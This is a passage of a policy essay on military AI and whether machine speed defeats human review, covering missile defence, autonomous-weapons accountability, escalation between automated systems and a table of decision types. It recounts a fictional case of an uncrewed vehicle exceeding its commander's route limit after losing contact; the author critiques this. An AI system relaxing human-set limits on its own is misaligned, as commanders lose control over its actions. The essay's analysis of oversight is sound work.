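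The claim that machine speed defeats human review is easiest to accept for defence against fast attacks. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 15 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 50 seconds. If ten appear at once and an officer needs 10 seconds to check each one, she will have checked only five by the time they arrive.

Delay can also kill people when the attack is slower. If a rocket crew is firing at a town every two minutes, the crew can fire five more rockets during a ten-minute review. Soldiers under fire could also be killed while they wait for help.

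The third reason is that an opponent may determine how fast a military must act. Kendall (2026) writes in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* that some states will use lethal autonomy regardless of ethical concerns. He also doubts that a ban could work, because the difference between a weapon that waits for a person and one that doesn't may be a single digital switch, which a state could easily hide from inspectors.

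Kendall would instead hold people accountable, including designers, testers, buyers, operators and political leaders. He suggests strict liability in some cases, so that prosecutors or victims wouldn't have to prove fault, and a higher standard for harm to civilians when machines decide. A designated official would certify compliance, as one does for the airworthiness of aircraft. These proposals would give everyone involved a reason to test carefully, though punishment would come too late to prevent the strike that led to it.

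The Department of War's strategy says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend, but much of that passage is about how quickly the department adopts and updates AI. A force could install a new model in 30 days and still give each reviewer an hour to review a decision. Making a particular decision faster helps only if the enemy or the danger is moving faster than the review.

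Military opinion is also divided. DiNapoli (2026), a US major, argues in *The End of the Loop* for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues try to keep machine speed without giving up human authority. Their concept of "meaningful human command" extends mission command to machines, because constant supervision slows a machine and requires a radio link that an enemy can attack.

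In their fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle must take a wounded soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one under trees that is slower than the open road but better hidden. The commander tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey.

The vehicle slows to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander's approval arrives when it is already partway round.

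Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an evacuation it probably is. On a 40-minute journey, the detour would exceed the limit by less than a minute, and the soldier could die if the vehicle waited. But the vehicle relaxed its own limit because it had lost contact. If an armed drone did the same with the boundary of its search area, the commander's limits would stop working when nobody could check on the drone.

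The proposal therefore answers the argument only if some limits are absolute. The commander could let the machine trade time against concealment but forbid it ever to leave an area or attack a new type of target. A Finnish government defence report, quoted by Vasankari, takes a compatible position: a human must always decide whether to use lethal force, but this doesn't always require a live link if the military can ensure responsible behaviour in other ways.

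### When two fast systems react to each other

If both sides automate, their systems may react to each other before any leader understands what is happening. The case for speed usually assumes instead that one side is faster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the interaction between automated systems to the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive US share prices down within minutes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical war in which states program their red lines into drones, and each automatic response crosses another red line.

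Speed alone doesn't cause such a spiral. Suppose two systems take turns responding. If each response is 20 percent stronger than the last move, the 20th response is about 38 times as strong as the original move (1.2²⁰), but if each is 20 percent weaker, the 20th is about 1 percent as strong. Faster responses leave leaders less time to stop a growing exchange. They have 20 hours before the 20th response if each takes an hour, but 100 seconds if each takes five seconds.

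During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract helped stop the fall in prices. An exchange can impose a pause on all its traders, but nobody can impose one on two enemies. Each force can still limit its own software, for example by requiring a leader's approval for any response stronger than the attack it answers.

A single mistake could start the exchange. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers a proxy war in which autonomous weapons misidentify a target and hit a great power's forces. It judges that AI in proxy wars is somewhat likely to make great-power war more probable overall, but notes that AI could improve early warning and crisis management, and leaves several counterarguments unresolved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that a state may be unable to explain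 why its AI failed or promise that the failure won't happen again, which would make the other side less likely to accept that it was an accident. It recommends that states agree, before they deploy autonomous weapons, on how they would communicate about such failures.

The evidence for such a spiral comes mostly from analogies, scenarios and simulations, so nobody can say how likely it is. The risk is still a good reason to keep automatic responses out of decisions that could widen a war, where leaders most need time to check whether an attack was deliberate.

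### Sorting decisions

Some proposals sort decisions by risk. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks and leave the final decision on high-risk ones to people. That rule fails when a high-risk decision must be made in seconds. The time available and the chance of undoing a mistake matter too, as four cases show.

| Decision | Time available | Can the force undo it? | Possible result of a mistake |
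|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to a minute | No, whether it fires or waits | A downed airliner or a sunk ship |
| Rerouting a convoy | Minutes to hours | Usually | Late supplies or an ambush |
| Attacking a moving target | Minutes | No | Dead civilians |
| Attacking a target planned in advance | Days to years | No | A destroyed school or hospital |

In missile defence, all four steps of the argument hold for the individual shot. The software's classification settles the outcome, and nobody has time to repeat the work. But people can still use judgement beforehand, when they choose the classification criteria, the defended area and the conditions for automatic fire. Poor choices of this kind contributed to the Patriot shootings. Making these choices in advance is more reliable than it would be for an LLM agent, because conventional software needn't change between the test and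 the battle.

Realistic trials could change this assessment. They should include friendly aircraft that don't answer radio queries and compare automatic fire with a crew that has an independent air picture. If the crew prevented many wrong shots and let few missiles through, waiting for a person would be worthwhile. Better sensors could also help, because a ship that detected the missile at 60 kilometres instead of 15 would have 200 seconds to respond instead of 50.

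The argument that machine speed defeats human review fails for convoy rerouting. Software may do nearly all the interpretation, but an officer usually has time to check the route and can still recall the convoy. The argument would be stronger if records showed that officers rarely noticed dangerous routes, or that convoys often reached the danger before anyone could recall them.

The argument is most convincing for moving targets. If an agent finds a vehicle, decides which reports matter and gives an officer 20 seconds to read its summary, her approval adds very little. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends deciding where AI is safe enough to use before adding a trained person to oversee it. By that standard, a force shouldn't use an agent this way until it has shown that reviewers can catch the agent's mistakes.

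The two most helpful measurements would be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in exercises under real time limits, and how often speed was necessary. If drone footage of 100 past strikes showed that 70 of the vehicles stayed in view and threatened nobody for another half hour, the force could have used that time to check them. If nearly all of them had escaped or opened fire within a minute, the case for speed would be much stronger.

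When targets are planned in advance, old records and software may determine which ones are listed, but someone usually has time to check the list against independent evidence. The third step of the argument therefore fails, unless commanders are too rushed to allow the check, as they reportedly were before the Minab strike. Planted errors would be a useful test here too. If reviewers with a week for each target and access to the original evidence still missed most of the errors, lack of time couldn't be the explanation, and the argument would also apply to planned targets.
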